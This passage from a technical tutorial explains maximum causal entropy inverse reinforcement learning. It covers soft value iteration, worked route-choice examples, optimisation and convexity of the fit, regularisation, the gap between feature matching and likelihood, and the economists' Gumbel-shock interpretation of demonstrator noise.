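In a Markov decision process with a Markov policy, each action depends on the history only through the current state, so the causal entropy equals the sum Σ H(Aₜ | Sₜ) in the previous formula.

Suppose the agent in the risky-path example takes each option half the time. The causal entropy is log 2, because nobody could have predicted the choice beforehand. The ordinary conditional entropy is zero, because it also conditions on later states, which reveal the choice since only the safe path passes through an intermediate state. Ziebart and colleagues note that causal entropy is never smaller than ordinary conditional entropy, since information from the future cannot increase uncertainty.

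MCE IRL chooses the policy with the greatest causal entropy among those whose feature expectations match the observed averages. This policy also minimises the worst-case prediction loss, a guarantee that the 2008 treatment of random transitions lacks. The journal version, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), presents the method more generally, as a way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. In IRL, the unknown process is the demonstrator's policy and the known one is the environment.

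### Soft value iteration

The derivation begins as before, with a multiplier θₖ for each feature. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy, the quantity to maximise is

E[Σ (θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ))].

This is a planning problem in which the reward at each step is increased by a bonus, −log π, that is larger for unlikely actions. Like other planning problems, it is easiest to solve backwards.

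At the last step, let Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). The best policy maximises Σ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − log π(a | s)], with probabilities that add up to one. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that Q(s, a) − log π(a | s) must be the same for every action, so π(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Putting these probabilities back into the sum gives log Σ exp Q(s, a), which is the value V(s) of being in state s. One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and then, on average, the value of the next state. The same calculation works at each earlier step, so in general

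Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a],
V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),
π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

with γ = 1 if there is no discounting. This procedure is soft value iteration. Ordinary value iteration has the same first line but takes the maximum of Q in the second. The logarithm of the sum is a "soft" maximum, which is always a little higher than the largest Q. Two actions that are both worth −1, for example, give a state a value of −0.31.

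The 2008 approximation also works backwards through the states, but it replaces E[V(s′)] with log Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′), which gives far too much importance to good outcomes. In the risky-path example, the safe path is worth 1 under both methods. The shortcut is worth 0.31 under the 2008 approximation but −49.5, the average of 1 and −100, under the causal model. The causal model therefore gives the shortcut a probability of 1/(1 + exp(50.5)), or about 10⁻²².

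The causal model can also fit the careful demonstrator. Its log-odds of taking the shortcut are (θ_d − θ_g)/2. If she takes the shortcut once in a hundred trips, the log-odds are log(1/99), or about −4.6, so the fitted reward for disaster is about 9.2 units lower than the reward for reaching the goal. This figure depends on the assumption that she judges gambles by their average reward, so that an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth as much to her as a certain 1.

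### A backward pass by hand

The commuter example, with weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.2 per dollar, can be changed so that the free bridge is unreliable. Three times in four, the bridge takes her to the usual junction. Otherwise, roadworks divert her onto a side road, where she has no further choices and needs another 40 minutes to reach the office. The pass starts with the places nearest the office and works back to her home.

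| Place | Action | Q | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either junction | Ring road | −1 | −0.687 | 0.731 |
| Either junction | City centre | −2 | −0.687 | 0.269 |
| Side road | Continue | −4 | −4 | 1 |
| Home | Toll bridge | −1.6 − 0.687 = −2.287 | −2.030 | 0.774 |
| Home | Free bridge | −2 − (0.75 × 0.687) − (0.25 × 4) = −3.515 | −2.030 | 0.226 |

The 2008 approximation would put 34% of her trips on the free bridge instead of 23%. In its distribution over trajectories, only 1.2% of the free-bridge trips meet the diversion, compared with the true figure of 25%.

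A forward pass then gives the expected feature totals. It starts from home and multiplies the action probabilities by the true transition probabilities to find how often she reaches each place. Under these probabilities, her average trip takes 26.5 minutes and costs $2.32. The gradient is again the observed averages minus the expected ones.

Without the roadworks the transitions are deterministic, and the causal model reduces to MaxEnt IRL. The expectation E[V(s′)] is then just V(s′), so

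log π(aₜ | sₜ) = θ · φ(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Without discounting, V(s) is now the logarithm of the sum Z(s) that MaxEnt IRL uses at each junction. The intermediate values again cancel along a route, leaving the MaxEnt formula with Z = exp(V(s₀)). For the commuter, the probability of taking the toll bridge falls to 0.599, and the probability of taking the toll bridge and then the ring road is 0.599 × 0.731 = 0.438. Dividing exp(−2.6) by the sum of the exponentials for all four routes gives the same number.

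With random transitions, the cancellation leaves a remainder of E[V(s′)] − V(s′) at each step. The remainder is negative when the outcome was better than expected and positive when it was worse. If an agent tries the shortcut and reaches the goal, the outcome is worth 50.5 more than expected, so the remainder is −50.5. The probability of an action therefore depends on its expected value when the demonstrator chose it, regardless of how it turned out.

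### Experiments with random transitions

The most direct comparison between the two treatments is a simulated pursuit game in the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues. Three agents take turns moving on a four-by-four grid, and the chase continues even after they meet. Each agent has a mobility between 0.2 and 1, which is the probability that an attempted move succeeds, and a liking between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. The researchers computed optimal policies for several planning horizons, and the agents acted by picking a horizon at random and taking the best action for that horizon. In the resulting games, some evaders helped their pursuer corner a more desirable target so that the pursuer would spare them.

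The researchers generated six such games with different mobilities and likings. For each game, they fitted the models on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested them on a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better than the 2008 approach. This result is more convincing because the agents' noise came from varying planning horizons and not from the model's own formula, but it is based on only six simulated games. The researchers also had to fit each agent's policy in turn while holding the others fixed, which may not find the best solution.

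The helicopter experiment tested whether a learned cost function can produce good control. For the demonstrations, the researchers added noise to a controller designed for hovering and used it to fly five trajectories of 100 steps in a simulator with random disturbances. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, soft value iteration has a closed-form solution even though the actions are continuous. The researchers fitted the causal model and maximum margin planning to these flights, computed the optimal controller for each learned cost function, and scored it on the true cost function. The controller from the causal model was always at least as good as the noisy demonstrator and often better. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function had an optimal flight whose features matched those of the noisy flights.

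In a third experiment, the demonstrator could not see the full state. A simulated mechanic faced a car that would not start and could test or replace one component at a time. Each action had three features: its cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time it took. Causal conditioning suits this problem because a mechanic who replaces the battery before testing it should not be modelled as though he knew the test result. The mechanic chose the action whose value was highest after Gaussian noise was added to each. Even with a tenth of the training data, the causal model predicted his choices better than a simple Markov model, which predicts actions in proportion to their past frequency. The causal model's error rate soon approached the minimum that the mechanic's randomness allowed. The Markov model is a weak baseline, though, because it does not use any information about costs or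 how the car works.

None of these tests compared the fitted weights with the true ones, although the researchers had chosen them themselves. The comparison would have been especially interesting for the mechanic, because his weights show whether he is trying to save the owner money, finish quickly or increase his own profit.

Ziebart's thesis includes human data from Pittsburgh taxi trips and several weeks of indoor pedestrian movements. The taxi data can't show an advantage for causal entropy, because maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy are the same method on a deterministic road network. The thesis also covers multiplayer games with random transitions. In a related 2011 paper (abstract on Ziebart's homepage, *Brian Ziebart*), the strategies to be predicted came from other mathematical definitions of equilibrium rather than from human players.

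### Discounting and infinite horizons

With a fixed number of steps, the causal policy can depend on how much time is left, since an action whose reward comes five steps later is useless with three to go. With an infinite horizon, the time left never changes, so a single policy is enough. Soft value iteration then has no last step to start from, so the analyst starts with any guess for V and repeats the update until V stops changing. Gleave and Toyer cite a proof that this converges to a unique answer whenever γ is below 1.

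Without discounting there may be no answer. Suppose the driver who circles either of two blocks, at a reward of −0.5 per circuit, can do nothing else and never stops. The choice of block adds log 2 to each circuit, so V = log 2 − 0.5 + γV. With γ = 1 this has no solution, but with γ = 0.9 the value is 1.93. It is positive, although every circuit has a negative reward, because the entropy bonus is larger than the cost. Another approach drops the discount and maximises the average per step. In that case the equation for V becomes

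ρ + V(s) = log Σ exp(θ · φ(s, a) + E[V(s′) | s, a]),

where ρ is the long-run average of reward plus entropy. For the circling driver, ρ is 0.19 per circuit.

Discounting multiplies the entropy at step t by γᵗ, just as it does the reward. Gleave and Toyer show that maximum likelihood then matches the discounted features only if each action's probability is raised to the power γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the action at t = 20 counts for 12% as much as the first, so the weights depend mostly on the demonstrator's early actions. The adjusted probabilities no longer sum to one over all trajectories, so the result is not strictly a likelihood.

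Real demonstrations end, but an analyst can treat them as infinite by adding a final state in which the demonstrator stays forever, with its own reward for the model to learn. Gleave and Toyer warn that many programs leave this reward out, which implicitly sets it to zero. If the learned reward is then positive at every step, it favours staying active for as long as possible, and if it is negative, it favours finishing quickly, whatever the demonstrator was trying to do. They cite Kostrikov and colleagues, who found that a constant positive reward was enough to produce seemingly competent hopping in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose trial ends when it falls. For comparing existing algorithms, Gleave and Toyer recommend tasks with a fixed number of steps, where staying active longer is impossible.

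## How are the weights computed, and does the fit have a single answer?

No formula gives the MCE IRL weights directly, so a program starts from a guess and improves it. Gleave and Toyer set out the usual loop, which alternates between planning with the current weights and correcting them:

1. Choose starting weights, for example zero for every feature.
2. Plan backward. Soft value iteration with the current weights gives the probability of each action in each state.
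3. Push probabilities forward from the starting states, as in the commuter's forward pass, to find how likely each state is at each step.
4. Add up the features of every state and action, weighted by these probabilities. The result is the model's feature expectations, μ(θ).
5. Change the weights to θ + α(f̃ − μ(θ)), where f̃ holds the observed averages and α is a step size.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when μ(θ) is close enough to f̃.

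The two passes take nearly all the computing time. If any action can lead to any state, each pass needs about |S|² × |A| multiplications per time step, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A road network needs far fewer, because each road leads to only a few others. Snoswell and colleagues fitted a MaxEnt model to taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments and 594,933 possible turns. A pass over 400 time steps needs about 240 million calculations if it considers only possible turns, compared with 34 trillion if it checks every pair of segments. Training one model still took about eight hours on a 24-core machine.

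The program uses only f̃ from the demonstrations, so an iteration takes no more computation for ten thousand trips than for ten if they all end in the same place. A route model needs a separate backward pass for each destination.

### Choosing the step

The simple update in step 5 can be very slow. The driver's three routes have kilometres and tolls of (4, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the 100 trips split 21, 58 and 21 among them. At zero weights, the gap f̃ − μ(θ) is −0.123 for both features. A step size of 1 therefore moves both weights from 0 to −0.123, but the answer is −1.016. The table compares this update with Newton's method, which divides the gap by the curvature of the loss. The two weights are equal throughout, so the table shows one value for both.

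| Iteration | Plain gradient | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.123 | −1.110 |
| 2 | −0.233 | −1.015 |
| 3 | −0.329 | −1.016 |
| 10 | −0.744 | −1.016 |
| 20 | −0.943 | −1.016 |
| 36 | −1.007 | −1.016 |

Each plain gradient step removes only about 12% of the remaining error. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, a step of size α multiplies the error by roughly 1 − αh. When both weights change by the same amount, the effect on each route depends on the sum of its kilometres and tolls, which is 4, 3 and 4 on the three routes. These sums are so similar that the change barely affects the driver's choices, and the curvature is only 0.11 to 0.125.

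A larger step does not solve this problem, because it fails in the other direction, where one weight rises and the other falls. The curvature in that direction depends on the difference between kilometres and tolls, which is 4, 1 and −2. It is 3 at the start and 1.89 at the solution. When the step size α times the curvature h is above 2, each step makes the error larger, so near the solution α cannot exceed 1.06. At the start even a step size of 1 is too large for this direction, and the run in the table works only because the two gaps happen to be equal.

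Exponentiated gradient updates multiply each weight by a factor instead of adding to it. If cₖ = −θₖ is the cost of feature k, the new cost is cₖ exp(−α(f̃ₖ − μₖ)). Costs therefore stay positive, which is convenient when the analyst is sure that drivers dislike kilometres and tolls. Close to the answer, this method also removes about 12% of the error per step. Forcing costs to stay positive can hide a problem. With a split of 90, 5 and 5, the exact fit has weights that imply the driver likes both kilometres and tolls, but a program that allows only costs would give weights that imply the driver is indifferent to kilometres and dislikes tolls.

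Newton's method needs the full matrix of curvatures, which takes extra computation when there are many features. Quasi-Newton methods estimate this matrix from how the gap changes between iterations. Snoswell and colleagues used one of them, L-BFGS-B, which also accepts upper and lower limits on each weight. Newton's first step overshoots here, and quasi-Newton methods usually shorten such steps.

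### Convexity and curvature

All of these updates lead to the same place, because the feature-matching loss is convex. For MCE IRL the loss is

L(θ) = V(s₀) − θ · f̃,

where V(s₀) is the soft value of the starting state. This value is the largest total of expected reward and causal entropy that any policy can achieve. For one fixed policy, that total is θ · μ(π) plus a constant, so its graph against θ is a straight line (or a plane, with more weights). The maximum of a collection of such functions is always convex, and subtracting θ · f̃ only tilts it. The loss therefore has no false valleys in which a search could get stuck.

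The slope of the loss is μ(θ) − f̃, so its curvature matrix H measures how the model's feature expectations respond to a change in the weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula

H = β⁻¹ Σₜ E[AₜAₜᵀ].

The temperature β multiplies the entropy bonus and is 1 in the standard method. The feature advantage Aₜ has one entry per feature: the feature's expected future total after the chosen action minus its expected future total just before the choice, both averaged over the model's own behaviour. A small increase in a feature's weight changes the log-probability of an action by approximately that increase times β⁻¹ times the feature's entry in Aₜ, so the weights have most influence where actions differ most in their expected future feature totals.

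With three routes and one choice, Aₜ is the chosen route's features minus the average features, and H is the covariance matrix of the features. At zero weights, each feature has a variance of 1.56 and the covariance between the two is −1.44, which gives the curvatures of 0.11 and 3.

When transitions are random, H leaves out the variation that comes from chance. Take the commuter whose free bridge has roadworks one time in four, with weights of −0.1 per minute and −0.2 per dollar. The variance of her driving time is about 100 square minutes, of which about 68 come from her choices of bridge and road and 32 from whether she meets the roadworks. Only the 68 appears in H, because meeting the roadworks is no evidence of what she wants. Units also matter a lot to the plain gradient method. Her minutes vary far more than her dollars, so the step size has to stay below about 0.03, and the slowest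 part of the error then shrinks by little more than 1% a step.

If H is positive definite, meaning that the loss has positive curvature in every direction, the loss has at most one minimiser. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions with zero curvature are the same at every θ, so the analyst can check this condition by calculating H at zero weights, before recording any trips. Adding a third feature to the three-route example would violate the condition, because some combination of the three weights would have no effect on the two independent log-odds. Several sets of weights could then minimise the loss, but they would all produce the same probability distribution over trajectories.

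### When no finite weights fit

The loss can have positive curvature everywhere and still have no minimiser. Suppose all 100 drivers take route B. Setting both weights to −5 gives route B a probability of 98.7%, and setting them to −10 gives it 99.99%. Scaling the weights up further keeps lowering the loss towards zero, which it never reaches. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 would bring both weights to about −4.5 after 100 steps and −6.9 after 1,000, so the reported weights would depend on when the analyst stopped. The ratio of the weights is also arbitrary, since scaling up any two negative weights drives the loss towards zero if each is less than twice the other in magnitude.

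A finite minimiser exists exactly when f̃ lies in the interior of the set of feature expectations that policies can produce. If some combination of features is the same under every policy, the set is flat, and "interior" means away from its edges. Finite weights give every action some probability, so the model's averages are always inside this set. For the three routes, the set is a triangle with the routes at its corners. The observed averages of 2.21 kilometres and 1.21 tolls are inside the triangle, so finite weights can match them. If everyone took route B, the averages would be (2, 1), which is a corner, and no finite weights could match them.

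The same thing can happen to one feature among many. If none of the recorded trips uses a toll road, although some drivers could have done so, the average toll is at its lowest possible value and the fitted weight on tolls diverges to minus infinity. This is quite likely when there are few demonstrations and many features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the length of θ in advance, which ensures that a minimiser exists. If the minimiser lies at the limit, however, its size reflects the limit and not the data.

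With random transitions, the observed averages can fall outside the set. Suppose a driver chooses between a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, and a side road, which is equally likely to be clear and take 10 minutes or jammed and take 40. The side road takes 25 minutes on average, so every policy has an expected time between 20 and 25 minutes. On 100 trips, she takes the side road 40 times and meets only 13 jams. She would meet 13 or fewer about one time in fifty. Her average is then 19.9 minutes, which no policy can match, so the loss keeps falling without limit as the weight on minutes becomes more negative. The fit would imply that she has an extremely strong preference for saving time, although she chose the road that is slower on average for 40% of her trips.

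### Penalties on the weights

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2) Σ θₖ² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. Huang, Farahmand and colleagues use this penalty in *Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control and Its Application for Mental Simulation*, and interpret it both as a relaxation of the matching constraint and as a Bayesian prior belief that the weights are near zero. The constraint is relaxed because f̃ − μ(θ) = λθ at the minimum, so the model's average for each feature differs from the observed average by λ times that feature's weight. As a prior, λ = 0.01 corresponds to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on each weight, given 100 trips and deterministic transitions.

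With an L2 penalty, the fit always has exactly one finite answer, even when f̃ is impossible to match. For the 100 drivers on route B, λ = 0.01 gives weights of −3.33 and λ = 0.1 gives −1.52. Both are reasonable numbers, but λ mostly determines their size. When the drivers split 21, 58 and 21, λ = 0.01 matters much less, and the weights are −0.94, compared with −1.02 without the penalty.

An L1 penalty adds λ Σ |θₖ| and amounts to a tolerance. The penalised problem is equivalent to maximising causal entropy subject to

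|f̃ₖ − μₖ(π)| ≤ λ for every feature k.

If the other weights already bring the average of feature k within the tolerance λ of its observed value, θₖ is exactly zero. This is useful when there is a long list of features and many may not matter. The features need sensible units, because a tolerance of 0.05 means something different for kilometres than for dollars. The L1 penalty keeps the weights finite in the route B example, but it does not help if random transitions have pushed f̃ outside the possible range by more than λ.

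Setting the tolerance to the sampling error of the averages can distort the weights badly. With 100 trips split 21, 58 and 21, the standard error is about 0.1 for both kilometres and tolls. A tolerance of 0.1 shrinks both weights from −1.02 to −0.20, and a tolerance of 0.13 makes them zero. Because routes with fewer kilometres have more tolls, the two averages usually err in opposite directions, so the data determine their sum much more precisely than either average. Separate tolerances don't account for this and allow any model that is slightly too high on both averages, which is where the loss is flattest.

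### Feature matching is not always maximum likelihood

In MaxEnt IRL with deterministic transitions, matching features and maximising likelihood are exactly equivalent. With random transitions, maximising the action likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed actions in the observed states, usually leads to different weights than matching features does. Descriptions of these methods often treat feature matching and likelihood maximisation as the same thing. Arora and Doshi, for example, call them equivalent when describing a related method that works with distributions over policies.

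For a single trajectory that starts in s₀, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that

−β Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = [V(s₀) − θ · f(τ)] + Σ (V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′) | sₜ, aₜ]).

The left side is the negative log-likelihood of the actions, multiplied by the temperature. The square bracket is the feature-matching loss. The last sum is the remainder that random transitions leave when the intermediate values cancel, with its sign reversed. It measures how lucky the demonstrator was in those transitions. Over unlimited data it averages to zero, whatever policy she follows, so the two objectives agree in expectation even when the model is wrong. In a finite set of demonstrations, good and bad luck rarely cancel exactly, so the two objectives usually differ.

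The driver with the side road shows the effect. She takes the main road 60 times and the side road 40 times. The side road is 5 minutes slower on average, so maximum likelihood gives a weight of −log(60/40)/5, or −0.081 per minute, however many jams she meets. Feature matching uses her actual driving times:

| Jams in 40 trips | Average minutes | Weight from feature matching | Weight from action likelihood |
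|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 21.4 | −0.189 | −0.081 |
| 20 | 22.0 | −0.081 | −0.081 |
| 22 | 22.6 | +0.016 | −0.081 |

Two extra jams are enough to make it look as if she enjoys spending time on the road. Jams occur exactly half the time in the model, so it can reproduce her average of 22.6 minutes only by sending her down the side road on 52% of trips. Feature matching thus turns her bad luck into an apparent preference. This error shrinks with more trips, but it is large with 100.

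Gleave and Toyer had already pointed out the approximation in 2022. Their proof that the two gradients are equal assumes that the transitions in the data follow the true probabilities. A finite sample might not satisfy this, but they consider it a reasonable approximation for large datasets. Programs that use f̃ − μ(θ) as their gradient minimise the feature-matching loss, even if they are described as maximum likelihood.

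The problem with using the likelihood is that it is generally not convex when transitions are random, because the remainder is a difference between two convex functions, which need not be convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a small example with two states, x and y, and two decisions. The agent starts in x. Action a leads to y, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second decision, action a earns θₓ in state x and θᵧ in state y, and action b earns nothing. The data consist of one trajectory, in which the agent chooses b, arrives in y and chooses a.

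| θₓ | θᵧ | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.292 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.643 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.480 |

The weights in the middle row are halfway between those in the other two, yet they fit worse than either, which could not happen if the loss were convex. A search may therefore end at poor weights, depending on where it starts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether the likelihood can be maximised efficiently in general. For a small problem, an analyst could reasonably fit by feature matching first and then start a likelihood search from the result.

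Discounting makes the two objectives differ even when transitions are deterministic. Each step contributes r(sₜ, aₜ) + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) to the log-likelihood, and the next step's contribution includes −V(sₜ₊₁). When γ is below 1, the two V(sₜ₊₁) terms don't fully cancel, leaving −(1 − γ)V(sₜ₊₁). They do cancel in the discounted likelihood, which raises each action's probability to the power γᵗ. An analyst who thinks late decisions are as informative as early ones may prefer the ordinary likelihood, but the fitted model then generally won't match the discounted averages.

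### Approximations in existing programs

Snoswell and colleagues found that the 2008 algorithm computes inexact feature totals. The same problem occurs in a 2010 manuscript that revised the algorithm, and most implementations available online follow one of these two versions. The researchers' proof uses an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. In this environment, both algorithms predict the same number of visits to each state, whatever the reward. But the 2008 formula makes trajectories through high-reward states more probable, so the expected features must depend on the reward.

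The mismatch arises because the older algorithms compute state probabilities forward in time using the true transition probabilities, while the 2008 formula effectively changes them. In this environment the demonstrator has no influence on where she goes, so the older algorithms give the right visit frequencies and are wrong only as a gradient for the 2008 formula. The same kind of forward pass is exact for MCE IRL, because its policy does not change the transition probabilities.

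Snoswell and colleagues replaced the forward pass with one that is exact for the 2008 formula. For each transition, it sums the exponentials over all the ways to arrive and over all the ways to continue, then multiplies the two sums. They tested it on FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares on which an agent slips at random and may fall into a hole. They learned a reward from 50 demonstrations by an optimal agent, computed the best policy for that reward, and added up how far the policy fell short of the optimum when starting from each square. The total shortfall was 55 with the exact calculation, 634 with the 2008 algorithm and 597 with the 2010 version. The exact calculation also gave the demonstrations a much higher likelihood.

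One result suggests that calculating the 2008 formula exactly does not fix the formula itself. The optimal agent reached the goal in only about 82% of attempts, and the shortfall never disappeared with these demonstrations, however many there were. It fell to zero when the researchers kept only the successful attempts. We would expect this from a model that treats lucky outcomes as choices, since it should do best on data without bad luck.

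On the Porto taxi network, the 2008 algorithm did about as badly as random weights and much worse than predicting the shortest path. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh result, where Ziebart and colleagues matched 79% of the route distance. Transitions are deterministic in both cities, so the gap may be due as much to how the Porto researchers ran the algorithm as to its forward pass.

Two further implementation details affect speed and accuracy without changing the model. Trips have different lengths, and the basic exact algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the longest trip's length. Snoswell and colleagues pad shorter trips with an artificial final state, with rewards chosen so that the fitted weights stay the same. This makes the time proportional to that length instead of its square, which made the program about ten times faster on the 16-square grid and a hundred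 times faster on one with 64 squares. Accuracy can suffer because numbers such as the exponential of −800 are too small for double precision and become zero. Programs avoid this by working with logarithms and subtracting the largest value before taking exponentials.

The backward and forward passes can't be computed exactly when there are too many states to list. Huang and colleagues had this problem when predicting how one person in a video would move in response to another, because they described each pose by 819 numbers. They replaced the exact backward pass with regression. Starting from the last step, the program samples states and actions, adds the reward for each to the soft value of the next state, and fits a smooth function to the results, which it then uses to get the values for the step before. For the forward pass, the program simulates N trajectories and averages their features.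 The error of this average falls in proportion to 1/√N, however many numbers describe a state.

Snoswell and colleagues suggest a different kind of sampling for MaxEnt IRL, which needs no transition probabilities, but they warn that it may favour short demonstrations.

Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the penalised loss of their approximate weights can exceed that of the ideal weights. One term of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other, ε²/(2λ), does not, where ε combines the regression and simulation errors and λ is the strength of the L2 penalty. More demonstrations therefore cannot make up for poor planning, and a weaker penalty makes the bound more sensitive to planning errors.

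## What does the model assume about a demonstrator's mistakes?

In MCE IRL, the odds between two actions in the same state depend only on the difference in their Q values from soft value iteration:

π(a | s) / π(b | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

A demonstrator who follows this rule makes larger mistakes less often. She takes an action that is 1 unit worse than the best one 37% as often as the best one, and an action that is 5 units worse only 0.7% as often.

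### Cheap and costly mistakes

The simplest alternative is a fixed error rate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with related work in economics, describes a rule of this kind for programs that are still learning. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimated value so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one of the others at random. Suppose a driver passes two junctions, each with a right and a wrong exit.

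| Cost of the wrong exit | Probability of taking it in MCE IRL | Probability with a fixed error rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 47.5% | 10% |
| 5 units | 0.7% | 10% |

If the driver takes the wrong exit 10% of the time at both junctions, an analyst who fits the exponential rule to each junction will conclude that either mistake lowers her reward by log 9, or about 2.2 units. That is 22 times the true loss from the trivial mistake and less than half the true loss from the serious one.

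The model also assumes that noise is independent from step to step. Given the current state, a slip at the previous junction doesn't change the probability of a slip at this one. A driver who is in a hurry on some days and relaxed on others breaks this assumption, because her choices within a day are correlated.

### Planning for later noise

The model assumes that a demonstrator plans ahead knowing her later choices will be noisy. Suppose a driver can take road X, which leads straight to her destination for a total reward of −1, or road Y, which leads to a fork. At the fork she can take a good street, for a total of −1, or a slower one, for a total of −2. The table compares three drivers who all choose by the exponential rule but value the fork differently.

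| How the driver values the fork | Road X | Road Y | Probability of road Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| She expects to choose perfectly when she gets there | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| She expects to take the slower street sometimes and counts the loss | −1 | −1.27 | 43% |
| She counts the loss and adds the entropy bonus (MCE IRL) | −1 | −0.69 | 58% |

The first driver follows the action-based model, which adds noise to an ordinary optimal plan. The second driver avoids places where she might take a wrong turn, which seems the most sensible behavior if her wrong turns really are mistakes. For the MCE driver, by contrast, adding a slower street to the fork makes road Y more attractive, however slow the new street is. This is odd if she takes the slower street by mistake, but it makes sense if she sometimes has a good reason to take it.

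### Mistakes as unrecorded reasons

Economists reached the same formulas more than twenty years before MCE IRL by assuming that people have such reasons. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. He replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, whereas someone who looked only at mileage and minimised expected costs would replace every engine at the same mileage.

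The usual remedy was to add a random error to the optimal rule. Rust objected that this was "internally inconsistent", because Zurcher would be optimising in the theory but randomly failing to optimise in the statistical model. Rust proposed that the error term instead represent information that Zurcher had and the analyst did not. An odometer reading, for instance, is only one sign of an engine's condition.

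In this model, known as dynamic discrete choice, the reward for action a in state s is r(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random shock. The agent sees every action's shock before each decision, then takes the action with the highest total, including future rewards. The analyst sees only the state and the chosen action. In the version that gives the MCE formula, the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a shock is below x is exp(−e^(−x)), and the standard deviation is about 1.28.

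The derivation is short when there is only one decision. Let option i have reward rᵢ, and let S = Σ exp(rᵢ). The total for option k has the density

e^(−(x − rₖ)) × exp(−e^(−(x − rₖ))),

and the probability that option i's total is below x is exp(−e^(−(x − rᵢ))). Multiplying the density by this probability for every other option, and adding up over all x, gives the chance that option k is the best:

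P(k) = ∫ e^(−(x − rₖ)) exp(−S e^(−x)) dx

Substituting u = e^(−x) turns this into exp(rₖ) ∫ exp(−Su) du, where u runs from zero to infinity. The result is

P(k) = exp(rₖ) / S,

which is the MaxEnt formula with S in place of Z. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) also shows that the highest total itself has a Gumbel distribution, centred on log S. Its mean is log S + 0.577, and 0.577 is also the mean of each shock, so if we shift the shocks to have a mean of zero, the expected highest total is exactly log S.

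When the agent makes several decisions, Q(s, a) replaces the reward. She does not know a state's shocks before she reaches it, so she values the state at the expected maximum over actions of Q(s, a) plus the shock, which is log Σ exp Q(s, a). This is the soft value V(s), and the equations are those of soft value iteration. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) derives these equations in two ways, from shocks and from an entropy bonus.

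The driver prefers the fork because she will know when she arrives which street suits her better that day, and a second street gives her another chance of a good one. She takes the slower street 27% of the time, always because something makes up for the delay. The shock for the street she takes is worth 0.58 on average, which is exactly the entropy of her choice. Rawat and Rust state the general result that the entropy bonus equals the expected value of the rewards that the agent sees and the analyst does not.

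This equivalence requires new shocks at every step. A shock may depend on earlier ones only through the recorded state, and it must not affect which state comes next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities* (2017), which presents the economists' model to readers familiar with IRL, restricts dependence between shocks in the same way. Rust admitted that the assumption is strong. An engine that runs badly this month will probably run badly next month, and Zurcher would remember the problem even if his records did not show it.

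### Why it matters which account is true

The two accounts can lead to opposite advice, for example about whether a navigation system should always send the driver with three routes along route B. Her weights on kilometres and tolls are both −1. She takes route B, which has a total reward of −3, on 58% of trips, and routes A and C, which each have a total reward of −4, on the rest.

If her other choices are mistakes, always taking route B would gain her 0.42 units per trip, as much as driving 0.42 fewer kilometres. If she has unrecorded reasons for those choices, it would lose her 0.55 units, because her average trip is currently worth log Z, or −2.45, including those reasons, and always taking route B would be worth −3. The weights, the predicted shares and the fit to the data are the same in both cases.

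Neither account is obviously right. For a commuter with a weight of −0.1 per minute, one standard deviation of the shock (1.28) is worth about 13 minutes. She may sometimes need to stop at a shop or avoid a street market, but she seems unlikely to have reasons worth that much for most of her choices on trips of 20 to 40 minutes, so some of the variation is probably error. The analyst cannot tell how much from route records alone, and would have to ask her or see whether she changes her mind when she learns the current travel times.

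Rawat and Rust say that the IRL literature treats entropy as a direct preference for mixing one's actions, and they doubt that people have such a preference. They also describe a third explanation, proposed by Matějka and McKay in 2015. Learning which option is best may take effort, and if entropy measures that effort, people's choices follow the same exponential formula. A driver who doesn't bother to check the traffic fits this description well. The result covers only a single decision, and Rawat and Rust note that extending it to a sequence would require modeling how the person's beliefs change over time.

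### Duplicate options

Under both accounts, the predictions depend on how the analyst lists the options. Suppose a mapping company enters route B twice under different names. Its exponential, 0.0498, then appears twice in Z, and the two entries' combined predicted share of trips rises from B's original 0.576 to 0.731. The shares of routes A and C each fall from 0.212 to 0.134. Because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the extra entry reduces the share of every other entry by the same proportion.

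The problem is that the model draws a separate shock for each copy, as if one might suit the driver today when the other did not. Real copies would share a shock, so the second would add nothing.

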